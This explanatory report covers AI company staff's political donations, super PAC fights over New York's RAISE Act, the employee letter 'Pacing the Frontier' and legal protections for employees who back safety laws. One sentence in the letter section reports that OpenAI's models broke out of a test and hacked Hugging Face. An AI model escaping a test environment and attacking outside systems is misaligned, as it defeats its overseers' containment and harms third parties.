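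Both groups are super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate their spending with them. A person can also give directly to a candidate's campaign, but only up to $3,500 per election, or $7,000 for a primary and a general election together, according to Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms*. The advantage of direct gifts is that the candidate decides how to spend the money.

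### The RAISE Act

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 resembled SB 1047. It covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. It required them to write safety protocols, report safety incidents within 72 hours and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

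Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to rewrite it to resemble SB 53. The new version applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and no longer bans them from releasing a dangerous model. The maximum fines fell to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept its 72-hour deadline, which is stricter than California's, and added an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

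*OpenAI's president is a Trump mega-donor* links the late changes to coordinated lobbying. OpenAI was among those that asked Hochul to bring the act closer to California's law. Most of the spending against Bores came after the industry won these concessions.

### The campaign against Bores

Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million in promised backing. Its leaders, Josh Vlasto and Zac Moffatt, said they would counter people who wanted to slow AI down and "erect a patchwork of regulation" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million* push against tougher AI laws). Its model was Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method as building a huge fund, punishing candidates who want stricter rules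 and rewarding friends in both parties.

The group's main committee had raised $75.8 million by the end of June 2026, about a third of it from the Brockmans. The founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had given another $50 million to the wider network, which had raised more than $140 million by October, according to Curi (2026), in *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*.

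Leading the Future denies that it opposes all regulation and says it wants federal rules. It argues that an AI bill would need 60 votes in the Senate, so anyone serious about safety should be building a broad coalition. Curi (2026) reported in *AI safety money floods into political races* that the group had supported more than 15 Democrats and more than 25 Republicans by the autumn.

The argument about votes is sound, but wanting one national standard doesn't explain the attack on Bores, who was running for Congress and could have voted for such a standard there. Defeating him would make more sense as a way to keep an advocate of strict rules out of the legislature that would write them, or to warn other state lawmakers. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund, told Curi that he started donating to candidates because he feared a "very deep-pocketed and ruthless" group would silence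 politicians.

According to Fearn (2026), in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*, Leading the Future spent about $8.2 million opposing Bores, and pro-safety groups spent more than $19 million supporting him. Much of the pro-safety money came from Public First, a super PAC network whose donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

### What staff asked and what OpenAI answered

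By spring 2026, OpenAI employees had complained to the policy team about the company's links to Leading the Future and some of the company's own lobbying. At a tense meeting in May, they pressed Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, to clarify the relationship with Leading the Future, according to one employee's account in Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*.

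OpenAI responded publicly on 1 June in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), writing that it had not given money to any super PAC, candidate or campaign. It said that employees, including Brockman, were free to donate money or advise campaigns, but that they "speak for themselves and not OpenAI" when they do. The company said it did not direct Leading the Future or know about its operations, and added, "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI or represents our company's views." It also criticised astroturfing, in which organisers disguise a paid campaign as a spontaneous one.

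Some of the staff welcomed the statement. Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher, said he disliked a lot of what he had heard about Leading the Future. Shantanu Jain, a technical researcher, said employees could now show the post to congressional staff.

OpenAI had left out how the group began. Lehane took part in early conversations with Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs about the need for industry-friendly policies, according to a Wall Street Journal passage quoted in the newsletter Obsolete. People in AI policy circles believe he also picked Vlasto as co-leader, and neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied it when Transformer asked. An OpenAI spokesperson said that Lehane had given advice while the group was starting up but was not currently involved.

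The evidence that OpenAI itself paid for any of this is weaker. Nathan Leamer runs Build American AI, a sister nonprofit of Leading the Future that does not have to name its donors. In May, Leamer texted Transformer that OpenAI was one of four funders, and later added that "the corporate funders all have a say". Leading the Future and OpenAI denied that OpenAI had given anything. Leamer also wrote that Build American AI gets its money from Leading the Future, so by "OpenAI" he may have meant Brockman.

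The Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, accused OpenAI of "outright lies" about its role in creating the super PAC. That accusation goes too far, because the June statement covers only donations and current control, and nobody has shown that it was wrong about either. But the statement would have led readers to think that OpenAI's policy chief had nothing to do with the group. In May, an OpenAI spokesperson had made the broader claim that the company had given Leading the Future no support of any kind, which is hard to reconcile with Lehane's advice.

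Brockman's gifts were also less clearly personal than he and OpenAI had suggested. He had told WIRED in February that his political donations served OpenAI's mission. Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist in Washington, wrote that congressional offices routinely said "OpenAI wants" and then described what Leading the Future wanted. An OpenAI employee who posts under the name Roon disagreed, saying the super PAC and the company's policy team held opposite views on some issues.

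About ten days after the statement, Brockman told staff on Slack that he had no plans to give more and felt terrible that the group had become "so much of a distraction for people here." The couple had been expected to donate another $25 million (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). Lovely (2026) credits the staff with the reversal in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*.

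Brockman's message supports that, since he said he regretted the effect on employees. But Leading the Future had said the money would arrive in the first quarter, and it did not, so the delay began before the May meeting. Either the earlier complaints had already had an effect, or he also had some other reason to hesitate.

### What the employees gave

The news site Mission Local examined federal election filings from January 2025 to June 2026 and found that 16 OpenAI employees had given a total of $86,000 to Bores's campaign and 17 had given $93,000 to Wiener's. The average was about $5,400 per donor for each candidate, not far below the legal maximum.

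A list that Transformer compiled from filings in early June names five people who had already given the maximum $7,000 to both Bores and Wiener: Leo Gao, Evgenia Nitishinskaya, Julie Steele, Jason Wolfe and Gabriel Wu. The two candidates were running on opposite sides of the country, and the most obvious thing they had in common was that each had sponsored an AI safety law. People who gave the maximum to both were therefore very probably motivated by AI, whereas a gift to only one could have had many motives.

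The employers listed in the filings can be out of date. Transformer's list puts Todor Markov and Cullen O'Keefe under OpenAI, although both had already left. Their gifts made up $11,700 of the roughly $103,000 listed for the two candidates. Mission Local's later totals may include similar errors, but these would not change the overall pattern.

Most of the employees' money went to committees. According to filings up to the end of June, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer, gave $200,000 to Guardrails Alliance and another $200,000 to Dream NYC, a super PAC that supported Bores. Wu gave Guardrails Alliance $5,000. Guardrails Alliance told WIRED that Steele and Wolfe had also given $5,000 each and that at least three more current employees would appear in later filings, for a total of seven people and more than $215,000. Cerón Uribe gave about 93 percent of that total, though press reports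 presented the donations as a group effort.

Cerón Uribe told WIRED that his four years of safety research could be wasted unless it led to rules that held private companies accountable. He called the donation an "easy" decision because Guardrails Alliance was resisting Brockman and other technology billionaires who wanted to keep AI unregulated. Leading the Future, which prefers federal rules, would dispute that they wanted no regulation, but its preference did little to bring about the accountability he wanted in 2026, when Congress had passed no comprehensive AI rules.

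Alex Turner, who had resigned from Google DeepMind over its contract with the Pentagon, gave to Wiener for a narrower reason. He told Mission Local that no US law required AI companies to report cybersecurity incidents to the federal government. SB 53, which Wiener wrote, had created a similar duty at state level, so a donor who wanted a federal version had reason to help elect him to Congress.

By June, OpenAI staff had given about $584,000 to the two candidates and the two committees. The Brockmans gave Leading the Future $25 million, more than 40 times as much. Guardrails Alliance had raised about $742,000 by June, more than a quarter of it from Cerón Uribe and Wu. By October, Guardrails Alliance and its nonprofit arm had raised $11.7 million, and the seven employees' gifts made up less than 2 percent of that.

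Donating also exposed the employees more than signing an anonymous letter would have. Federal filings name anyone who gives a candidate more than $200 in total, along with the person's employer. The OpenAI employees who signed "A Right to Warn" while still at the company did so anonymously. Two years later, Wolfe, Steele, Wu and Cerón Uribe were openly funding a group that opposed their company president's group. Sneha Revanur, the president of Encode, told Fearn that the gifts suggested staff felt able to "criticize and even flatly oppose the actions of their leaders".

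The donors were still a small minority of OpenAI's staff. Wiener's 17 donors made up 1 percent even of the company's 2024 workforce. Like the signatories of the SB 1047 statement, they were self-selected, and many of the largest donors appeared to work on AI safety, according to Transformer. Unlike signing, donating required money, so the filings would not include employees who agreed with the donors but could not afford to give.

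### Why OpenAI backed Illinois's SB 315

That spring OpenAI had supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. Employees told the company they were disappointed. Within weeks it withdrew its support for the bill and endorsed a much stronger one, SB 315, which the state's legislature passed. Unlike SB 53, SB 315 requires outside audits of frontier models. OpenAI suggested that SB 315, SB 53 and the RAISE Act could together set the standard for a federal law, an idea Lehane called "reverse federalism".

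OpenAI reversed a specific position soon after staff objected to it. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that researchers and other employees believe they helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with lawmakers in several states. They had leverage because top AI researchers are scarce and can easily find work elsewhere. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives had to embrace regulation to keep these researchers. A critic close to the Trump administration complained that the researchers had "neutered" the company.

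An OpenAI spokesperson gave a different explanation, agreeing that there was a lot of internal debate but saying that "what ultimately drives our policy positions" was the technology and how quickly it was advancing. Other people close to the companies told Curi that executives were responding to a public backlash and to safety incidents, and had decided to shape rules they could no longer prevent. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to want states to copy one another, because similar laws in California, New York and Illinois would spare it much of the patchwork of state rules it had complained about since 2024.

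Staff pressure was probably not the whole explanation, because the super PAC Leading the Future had no AI researchers to placate but shifted in the same direction at about the same time. Build American AI endorsed SB 315 after it passed, though it warned that audits could become "politicized or ineffective", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Really Doesn't Like the Attention Its Co-Founder's Political Donations Are Getting*. Leading the Future then endorsed the RAISE Act, after having spent millions attacking the law's sponsor.

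Public opinion could have moved both OpenAI and Leading the Future. Or the super PAC may have been following OpenAI, in which case employees may have influenced it indirectly. Andreessen Horowitz, the super PAC's other main funder, seemed to be pushing in the opposite direction, since a group it backed opposed both laws.

If employees helped change OpenAI's position on Illinois, they did it mainly by complaining inside the company. News of their gifts to Guardrails Alliance came out in July, after the endorsement. Their complaints probably affected the timing and made it harder for OpenAI to keep supporting the liability shield. It is much less certain that the complaints were needed for the company to back SB 315, because it had other good reasons to do so.

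### Anthropic's staff and leaders give to the same side

Anthropic employees gave far more than OpenAI's, but they were not opposing their chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million to Public First in May 2026. Five Anthropic employees gave Public First a total of $2.2 million, and a sixth, the machine learning researcher Daniel Ziegler, gave $790,000 to Dream NYC. The sums below come from Mission Local and are based on filings up to June 2026.

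| Employer | Staff gifts to Bores's campaign | Staff gifts to Wiener's campaign | Staff gifts to pro-safety committees | Largest gift by a company leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $86,000 from 16 people | $93,000 from 17 people | $405,000 from 2 people | $25 million to Leading the Future, from Brockman and his wife |
| Anthropic | $254,000 from 45 people | About $200,000 from 34 people | About $3 million from 6 people | $1 million to Public First, from Amodei |
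| Google DeepMind | Not given | About $19,000 from 4 people | $250,000 from 1 person | Not given |

An Anthropic spokesperson told Transformer that employees gave "as private citizens", much as OpenAI had said of Brockman. There is no sign that the company told anyone to donate. Many people joined Anthropic because they already worried about AI risks. One of the five donors to Public First, Jan Leike, had left OpenAI after complaining that it put "shiny products" ahead of safety.

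But these gifts from Anthropic employees are weaker evidence of independent judgement than the smaller ones from OpenAI employees. An Anthropic employee who backed Bores did not risk a quarrel with management and may have been helping the company. Anthropic had given millions of dollars to a nonprofit linked to Public First, on condition that it not spend the money on elections. The gift could still have let the nonprofit spend more of its other money on campaigns.

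This support also hurt Bores politically. His opponents said Public First's money made him beholden to billionaires, and his supporters said something similar about candidates backed by Leading the Future. Voters who disliked AI companies funding elections had reason to be uneasy about both sides.

### Bores's defeat and the November campaign

Bores narrowly lost the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th Congressional District to Micah Lasher, a fellow state Assembly member. This was the result Leading the Future wanted in its best-known race. But pro-safety groups had spent more than twice as much as Leading the Future, so the race is poor evidence that the bigger spender wins.

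The primary was also a poor test of support for the RAISE Act. Lasher did not campaign as a friend of the AI industry, and in their election night speeches he and Bores both attacked "AI oligarchs" for trying to buy elections, according to The Information. Voters who wanted strict rules could have chosen either man. The race was close enough that almost anything might have decided it, so nobody can know whether the $27 million of outside spending did. Bores said afterwards that the money had "really served to elevate the issue of AI", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Leading the Future's later conduct fits his claim, though as the losing candidate he had reason to look for a consolation.

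The super PAC became much more cautious after the summer. By 26 October it had spent $7.4 million on general-election races, mostly in safe seats, and still had $34 million available. Sledge calculates that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending in 2026 had gone to contested general-election races. Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen told him that the companies had underestimated how much the public disliked data centres and AI that might take jobs. If Claypool is right, the industry's money had become a burden to candidates in close races, and OpenAI's employees had opposed their president's super PAC just as it was becoming unpopular with voters.

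Guardrails Alliance announced $1.2 million of advertising against three candidates whom Leading the Future had backed. Some Democrats warned that Guardrails Alliance's willingness to oppose members of their party could help elect Republicans less inclined to regulate AI. That was a reasonable worry about the strategy, but it did not apply to these three races, because two of the targets were Republicans and the third, the California Democrat Jimmy Gomez, faced a democratic socialist.

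Wiener, who had received slightly more from OpenAI staff than Bores had, advanced from the June primary to a competitive general election for Nancy Pelosi's seat in San Francisco. A win would not by itself have shown that donations from AI employees worked, because he had represented the city in the state Senate for years and $93,000 is a small part of what a contested congressional campaign costs.

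## "Pacing the Frontier": a staff letter that employers endorsed, July 2026

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build ways of slowing AI development in case the world ever needs them. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it the same day. OpenAI's employees had to contradict the company to support SB 1047 in 2024, but this time the company said it also wanted the government action they were requesting.

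### A single request

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) says that the leading AI developers, including the signatories' employers, believe they may be close to automating AI research, so that AI systems would do much of the work of designing and training their successors. Nobody knows how much this would speed up progress, but the letter describes "a real risk" that capabilities would grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. Society might then need time to improve security and oversight. No company or country wants to slow down alone, because its rivals might not follow, and nobody yet has a way to slow them all together.

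They therefore asked only that the US government back international work on tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not name the tools, but an agreement to slow down would need at least a way to check that everyone was complying. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that some experts have in mind something like nuclear arms control, with verification and limits on every side.

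The signatories did not ask for an immediate pause or any particular bill. The headline of a CNN report carried by ABC7, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), overstated their request. "Pacing the Frontier" gave no official a measure to sign or veto, as SB 1047 had given Newsom. A government could satisfy the signatories by funding research and opening talks with other countries, without restricting any company.

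A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that Anthropic had in June become the first frontier developer to call for a globally coordinated way to pause, and had revealed that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of Anthropic's internal code.

Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode, helped organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. A year earlier, OpenAI had issued a subpoena demanding Encode's communications about SB 53.

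### Who signed

On the day of publication, akrolsmir (2026) copied the list of signatories to the code-sharing site GitHub in *Pacing the Frontier*. The list had 1,134 entries, of which 867 were named and 267 were anonymous.

| Employer | Signatories | Share who were anonymous | A senior signatory | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | About a quarter | Dario Amodei, chief executive | Endorsed the statement |
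| OpenAI | 330 | Just under a fifth | Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist | Endorsed the statement |
| Google | 191 | About a third | Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind | No immediate response |
| Meta | 62 | Just under a fifth | Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI | Declined to comment |

The other 18 worked elsewhere, including at the smaller developers Thinking Machines and Inherent. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that the letter had 1,324 signatories by 2 August, including Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later left to start Safe Superintelligence.

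Of the people who signed on the first day, 583 worked at OpenAI, Google or Meta. By comparison, 37 current employees signed the SB 1047 statement in 2024. Some of the 583 had spoken out before, including Neel Nanda, the only current employee to sign "A Right to Warn" by name, and Joshua Achiam, who had criticised OpenAI's subpoena to Encode. The four OpenAI employees known to have given money to Guardrails Alliance by July also signed the letter, which OpenAI's chief scientist backed too.

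Andrew Trask, an AI researcher, divided the number of signatures from each company by its headcount on LinkedIn. He got 9.8 percent for Anthropic, 3.3 percent for OpenAI and 1.9 percent for Google DeepMind. Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces these figures in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The Google DeepMind figure is probably too high, because some of the signatories work in other parts of Google.

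Anthropic's chief executive had signed the statement, so its employees had little to fear from signing, but nine in ten had not done so by that evening. Some may have disagreed with it, but many probably hadn't heard of it in time or didn't bother. Many of the employees who didn't sign in support of SB 1047 in 2024 may have had the same reasons.

### Why some stayed anonymous

Of the signatories, 267 (23.5 percent) were anonymous. News reports on the SB 1047 statement mentioned anonymous signatories but did not count them, so the two shares can't be compared. Four of the five current employees who signed "A Right to Warn" were anonymous, which makes the 2026 signatories look much less afraid.

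About a quarter of Anthropic's signatories withheld their names, which is odd because they were agreeing with their own chief executive. If fear of the employer were the main reason, Anthropic should have had the lowest share of anonymous signatories. Its share was higher than that of Meta, which did not endorse the letter, although Meta's figure is based on only 62 people. Google fits the explanation better, because it took no public position and about a third of its signatories were anonymous.

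Timing may partly explain this. Staff circulated the statement before publication, so some may have signed without knowing that their company would endorse it. Others may have worried about people outside the company, such as future employers or strangers online. Vie McCoy of OpenAI, who signed by name, expected complaints from followers who want AI to advance as fast as possible.

The anonymous signatories don't seem to have said anything riskier than those who gave their names. Five of them left comments, and none accused an employer of wrongdoing. The most striking comment came from someone at Anthropic, who wrote that people inside the companies were debating whether AI would advance past human control in two years or in four. Swante Scholz of Google, who signed by name, was blunter about his employer, writing, "I worry my company is contributing to AI race dynamics".

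### How the companies responded

Anthropic wrote on X that it supported the petition, that its chief executive and several co-founders had signed it, and that its own research pointed to the need for such tools. OpenAI was less direct, saying that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to government-led work on the tools. That amounts to agreeing with both the letter's argument and its request. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) described both companies as having officially endorsed the letter.

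The next day Sam Altman told reporters on Capitol Hill that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language, Axios reported. *AI's manifesto war* (2026), another Axios article, attributed the help to "OpenAI researchers". If a few researchers commented on a draft, the statement was still the work of employees, but if the company's policy staff negotiated the wording, it was partly a company document. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligent AI, assumed without offering evidence that the companies' communications teams had fought hard over the phrasing.

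Meta declined to comment to CNN. On the day the statement came out, Mark Zuckerberg argued for making "personal superintelligence" broadly available, to guard against a future that a handful of companies and governments control. He may not have meant this as a reply, and a person could want both broad access and a way to slow down, but his priority was different from that of the statement his chief AI scientist had just signed.

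Google did not immediately respond to CNN. Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, had recently proposed an international body to set standards for new models, and Altman and Elon Musk had backed the idea. But Musk's AI company was the one developer that Mowshowitz found conspicuously missing from the signatures.

### Where the signatories disagree

Seventy signatories had left public comments by the end of the first day, and they agreed on little beyond the request. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." David Clyde, who works on training OpenAI's models, feared every path he could see without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Luke Bennett, a manager at Anthropic, saw nothing to lose in slowing down collectively. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories he had talked to "don't want a pause", but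 some others evidently want something close to one.

Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic, by contrast, did not believe the pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google warned that pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than one improvised in a crisis. Dawn Song, a vice-president of AI research at Meta, called pacing "a heavy-handed and potentially extreme measure" that the world might never need. Grace Atwood of Anthropic wanted companies to put more of their effort into safety rather than do less research.

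They also disagreed about who should act first. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, hoped companies would start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wanted binding regulation immediately. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wanted to begin with more domestic transparency about how companies train models and use them internally, which California's SB 53 already requires to some extent. Achiam hoped the tools would not be "expansive or excessive", and his colleague Joseph Krisciunas gave "a bit of a conflicted endorsement" because he was wary of how any government might use such powerful technology.

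They also disagreed about China. Michael Thiessen of Google wrote that China had indicated that it wanted to work together on safety. Alex Zhao of OpenAI thought that American companies could coordinate fairly easily and that an arms race with China was the much larger threat.

A legislator could not tell from the signatures how many signers would support a given bill. Song, for example, wanted any scheme to avoid "arbitrary thresholds" that fail to capture true risk. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 partly over its thresholds, and someone could sign "Pacing the Frontier" and still agree with the veto.

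### Vagueness

The most common criticism was that the signatories had asked for little that was specific. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, noted that they had left the pacing mechanisms undefined. Lauren Deason, a Meta employee who signed, agreed that "much more clarity will be needed" on what the phrase meant. Tim Fist, a policy researcher, pointed out that the statement proposed no specific interventions and lacked evidence of the risks strong enough to persuade lawmakers.

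Soares reviewed the statement clause by clause, and he liked its frankness about automated research but called the whole "softpedaling". He thought the signatories should have said that society may need the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control. He considered "pace" a weasel word. He also objected that mentioning security measures made the problem sound manageable by ordinary techniques, because he believed no human security would hold back machines that were rapidly improving themselves.

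Mowshowitz replied that the wording was deliberate and mostly right. People who disagree about the size of the danger, or about whether it is time to act, can still agree to prepare. He preferred Soares's version of the sentence but thought the word "stop" would have put off many signatories. Song defended the wording better in her comment, arguing that pacing is hard to design well and needs research and testing before anyone relies on it. It would be strange to ask for research into a mechanism and specify the mechanism in the same paragraph.

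That defense of the signatories holds for July 2026, but it won't for long. Fist suggested starting with more government capacity to monitor AI development and better enforcement of chip export controls. The signatories could have named a first step like these without settling how a slowdown would work, though each addition would probably have led some of them not to sign.

### Collusion and regulatory capture

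Competitors that agree to hold back their products risk breaking antitrust law, whatever their reasons. Among the signatories, Geoff Penington of OpenAI wrote that coordinating a slowdown would bring "a host" of antitrust and other problems, and Stephanie Chan of Google listed antitrust rules among the obstacles. The statement largely avoids this problem by asking the government to lead, since a government can authorise cooperation that companies could not safely arrange in private. Schulman's idea that companies start voluntarily carries more antitrust risk.

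Other critics suspected the companies of regulatory capture, meaning that they wanted rules to protect them from competition, or thought they were exaggerating their products' power as advertising. O'Callahan, a Google software engineer who signed by name, answered both charges in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026), writing that everyone he knew on the list was sincere. He suspected that people look for ulterior motives partly because it would be disturbing if the signatories meant what they said.

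His evidence is good against the charge of hype, at least for the people he knows. It is weaker against the charge of regulatory capture, because rules can protect the leading companies even if everyone who asked for them was honest. An agreement that slowed all developers equally would keep today's leaders ahead. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines made a similar point when he signed. He said that many proposals for a slowdown would put control of AI in a few hands, and that working on the design early was the best chance of avoiding this.

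The suspicion persisted into September. PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reported that experts and former government evaluators had told the Associated Press that month that the two companies appeared to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules. They were talking about the companies' rhetoric in general, but OpenAI had said in July that it hoped to help develop the pacing tools, which would give it some say over when those tools are used.

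O'Callahan also answered people who think China makes any agreement impossible. He argued that China's leaders have as much interest in controlling AI as anyone, and that its leading companies publish their models, so outsiders would notice if they stopped. The second point is only partly reassuring, because a company could keep publishing one series of models while training a stronger one in secret. He accepted that both sides would need ways to verify an agreement, which is roughly what the signatories wanted the government to work on.

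### What an employer's endorsement adds

The endorsements made the request easier to grant. In 2024 Newsom had to choose between a small number of employees and their employers, whereas in 2026 no frontier developer was openly lobbying against the statement. It is also significant when the head of a company asks for tools that could one day slow it down.

But the endorsement required almost nothing of Anthropic and OpenAI at the time, because the tools did not exist and no bill was before them. Willison notes that OpenAI had also signed an open letter that Microsoft organised in July in defence of openly released models. Its signatories warned against concentrating advanced AI in a few closed systems. The two positions are compatible, but models that anyone can download are among the hardest to slow down, and OpenAI did not have to say which aim it would put first. In 2023, too, it had favoured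 regulation in general, before opposing SB 1047.

Altman went further in September, writing that OpenAI would slow AI down without waiting for Congress, according to Constantin's *Sam Altman* (2026). He added that pacing did not mean stopping. If OpenAI acts on this, it will have done what the signatories said competition made difficult.

The companies' support made the statement somewhat weaker evidence of what employees think. The 37 in 2024 had contradicted their employers, but an Anthropic employee who signed in 2026 might have done so after years of thought or to agree with the boss. Altman's remark about the wording makes OpenAI's signatures harder to interpret too. The best evidence of independent judgement is the 253 signatures from employees of Google and Meta, because those companies did not endorse the statement. Even so, some of their senior managers also signed, and neither company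 had told the government to refuse.

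## What a signatory risks and what the law protects

There is no public record of a frontier developer dismissing or demoting anyone for backing an AI safety law. But news reports never named most of the 37 people who contradicted Google, Meta or OpenAI over SB 1047, and managers rarely explain why they pass someone over for promotion. The OpenAI safety staff known to have lost their jobs did so over other matters, mostly alleged leaks.

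### The possible costs

OpenAI has dismissed safety staff several times, each time giving a reason unrelated to their views. In April 2024 it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for alleged leaks (The Decoder, *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*). Aschenbrenner later said that HR had given him an official warning for sending the board his memo about security. According to Mowshowitz, he also said that the company had questioned him about his colleagues' loyalty.

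In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. An outsider could not rule out retaliation, but Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody could prove it in such a case.

A dismissed employee also loses unvested equity, the shares they would have earned by staying. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements put even vested equity at risk, though for refusing to sign a promise rather than for supporting a bill.

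Slower promotion and exclusion from sensitive work are feared but not documented. Joshua Achiam lost his team four months after he criticised OpenAI's subpoena to Encode, but he had not backed a bill and the company called the change routine. Companies also restrict access to unreleased models for ordinary security reasons, so an engineer left off a project after signing a letter might never learn whether the letter was a reason.

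Foreign staff who lose their jobs may have to leave the country. Someone on an H-1B, the usual US visa for skilled workers, generally has up to 60 days after the job ends to find another sponsor, change status or leave. Many AI researchers could find a new job in that time, but changing employers can set back an application for permanent residence. No signatory is known to have lost a visa this way, but the risk gives foreign staff a reason to sign anonymously or not at all, so lists of named signatories may under-represent them.

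### Why the First Amendment does not help

Most American employees work "at will", meaning their employer can fire them at any time without giving a reason. Someone fired for signing a letter therefore has to find a specific law that forbids the dismissal.

The First Amendment does not protect OpenAI and Google employees from retaliation by their employers, because it restricts the government and both companies are private. In *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), the Supreme Court ruled for a teacher whose school board had dismissed him for a letter to a newspaper about how the board raised and spent money. He could rely on the Constitution because his employer was a public body. A researcher at the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation who wrote to Newsom about a bill could cite that case, though a court would also weigh the agency's interests. A Google researcher who wrote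 the same letter could use the First Amendment only against the government, for example if California tried to fine the signatories.

### Political activity under California law

California fills much of this gap with two sections of its Labor Code. Section 1101 bars employers from having any rule or policy that forbids employees to take part in politics or tends to control their political activities. Section 1102 bars them from using the threat of dismissal to make employees follow or avoid a particular line of political action. An employer that breaks either section commits a misdemeanour, and the employee can sue for damages.

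Neither section mentions bills or open letters, but the courts have read "political activity" broadly. In *Gay Law Students Association v. Pacific Telephone* (1979), the California Supreme Court held that it includes promoting a cause or a candidate and associating with others to advance ideas. Asking a governor to sign a bill almost certainly qualifies. Donating to Alex Bores's campaign qualifies even more clearly, at least for an employee who works in California.

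The employee still has to show that politics was the reason for the punishment. Since 2024, state law has presumed retaliation if the punishment comes within 90 days of the protected activity, but the employer can rebut that presumption.

Two cases suggest the limits of legal protection. In *Ali v. L.A. Focus Publication* (2003), a state appeals court let a newspaper editor sue his publisher for allegedly firing him because he criticised a politician outside work. In *Couch v. Morgan Stanley*, the bank fired a financial adviser who had been elected county supervisor and would not choose between the two jobs. The federal courts sided with the bank because it had objected to the conflict between the jobs, not to his politics.

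An AI company could use the bank's argument against someone on its policy team. If an employee's job is to explain the company's position to legislators, the company can reasonably say that the employee cannot also lobby them for the opposite result. The argument is much weaker against an engineer. A company might also argue that a single firing is not a "policy" under section 1101, although other employees would learn from it what is likely to happen to them if they do the same.

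These protections depend on where a person works. New York's equivalent law lists running for office, campaigning for a candidate and raising funds as protected activities, so a letter about a bill may fall outside it. Google DeepMind is headquartered in London, where California's Labor Code does not normally apply.

### Acting together under federal labour law

Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they belong to a union. The Supreme Court applied this protection to political appeals in *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), after a paper company stopped employees from handing out a union newsletter in its plant. The newsletter urged readers to oppose writing Texas's right-to-work law, which bars compulsory union membership, into the state constitution. It also criticised a presidential veto of a higher minimum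 wage.

The Court ruled for the employees. It held that employees can seek to improve their lot at work by appealing to legislators as well as to their own managers. But it also said that some causes are too remote from employees' interests for section 7 to cover, and it did not say exactly where the limit lies.

Section 7 does not cover supervisors, meaning people who use their own judgement to hire, discipline or direct others on the company's behalf. The courts also exclude managers who help set company policy. Many research leads would therefore have no protection, and a chief scientist like Jakub Pachocki, who signed "Pacing the Frontier", would have none either. This matters because legislators and journalists are most likely to notice the senior names.

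An employee has six months to complain to the National Labor Relations Board, the agency that enforces the act. The board can order the company to reinstate the employee with back pay.

### Reporting a violation or a danger

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects employees in any job who tell a government agency or someone with authority inside the company about what they reasonably believe is a violation of law. The company faces the same high burden of proof as under SB 53. The section does not cover dangers that break no law, and it leaves employers free to act against employees who breach the confidentiality of trade secrets.

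SB 53 covers some dangers that break no law, but only if they are catastrophic and the employee's job involves that kind of risk. Greenberg Traurig notes that companies must give employees written notice of these rights every year.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Charles Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect AI employees nationwide who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. The danger would not have to involve a violation of law or be catastrophic as SB 53 defines the term. The bill would protect reports made within the company or to the authorities. It would also stop companies from using arbitration clauses signed in advance to keep disputes out of court.

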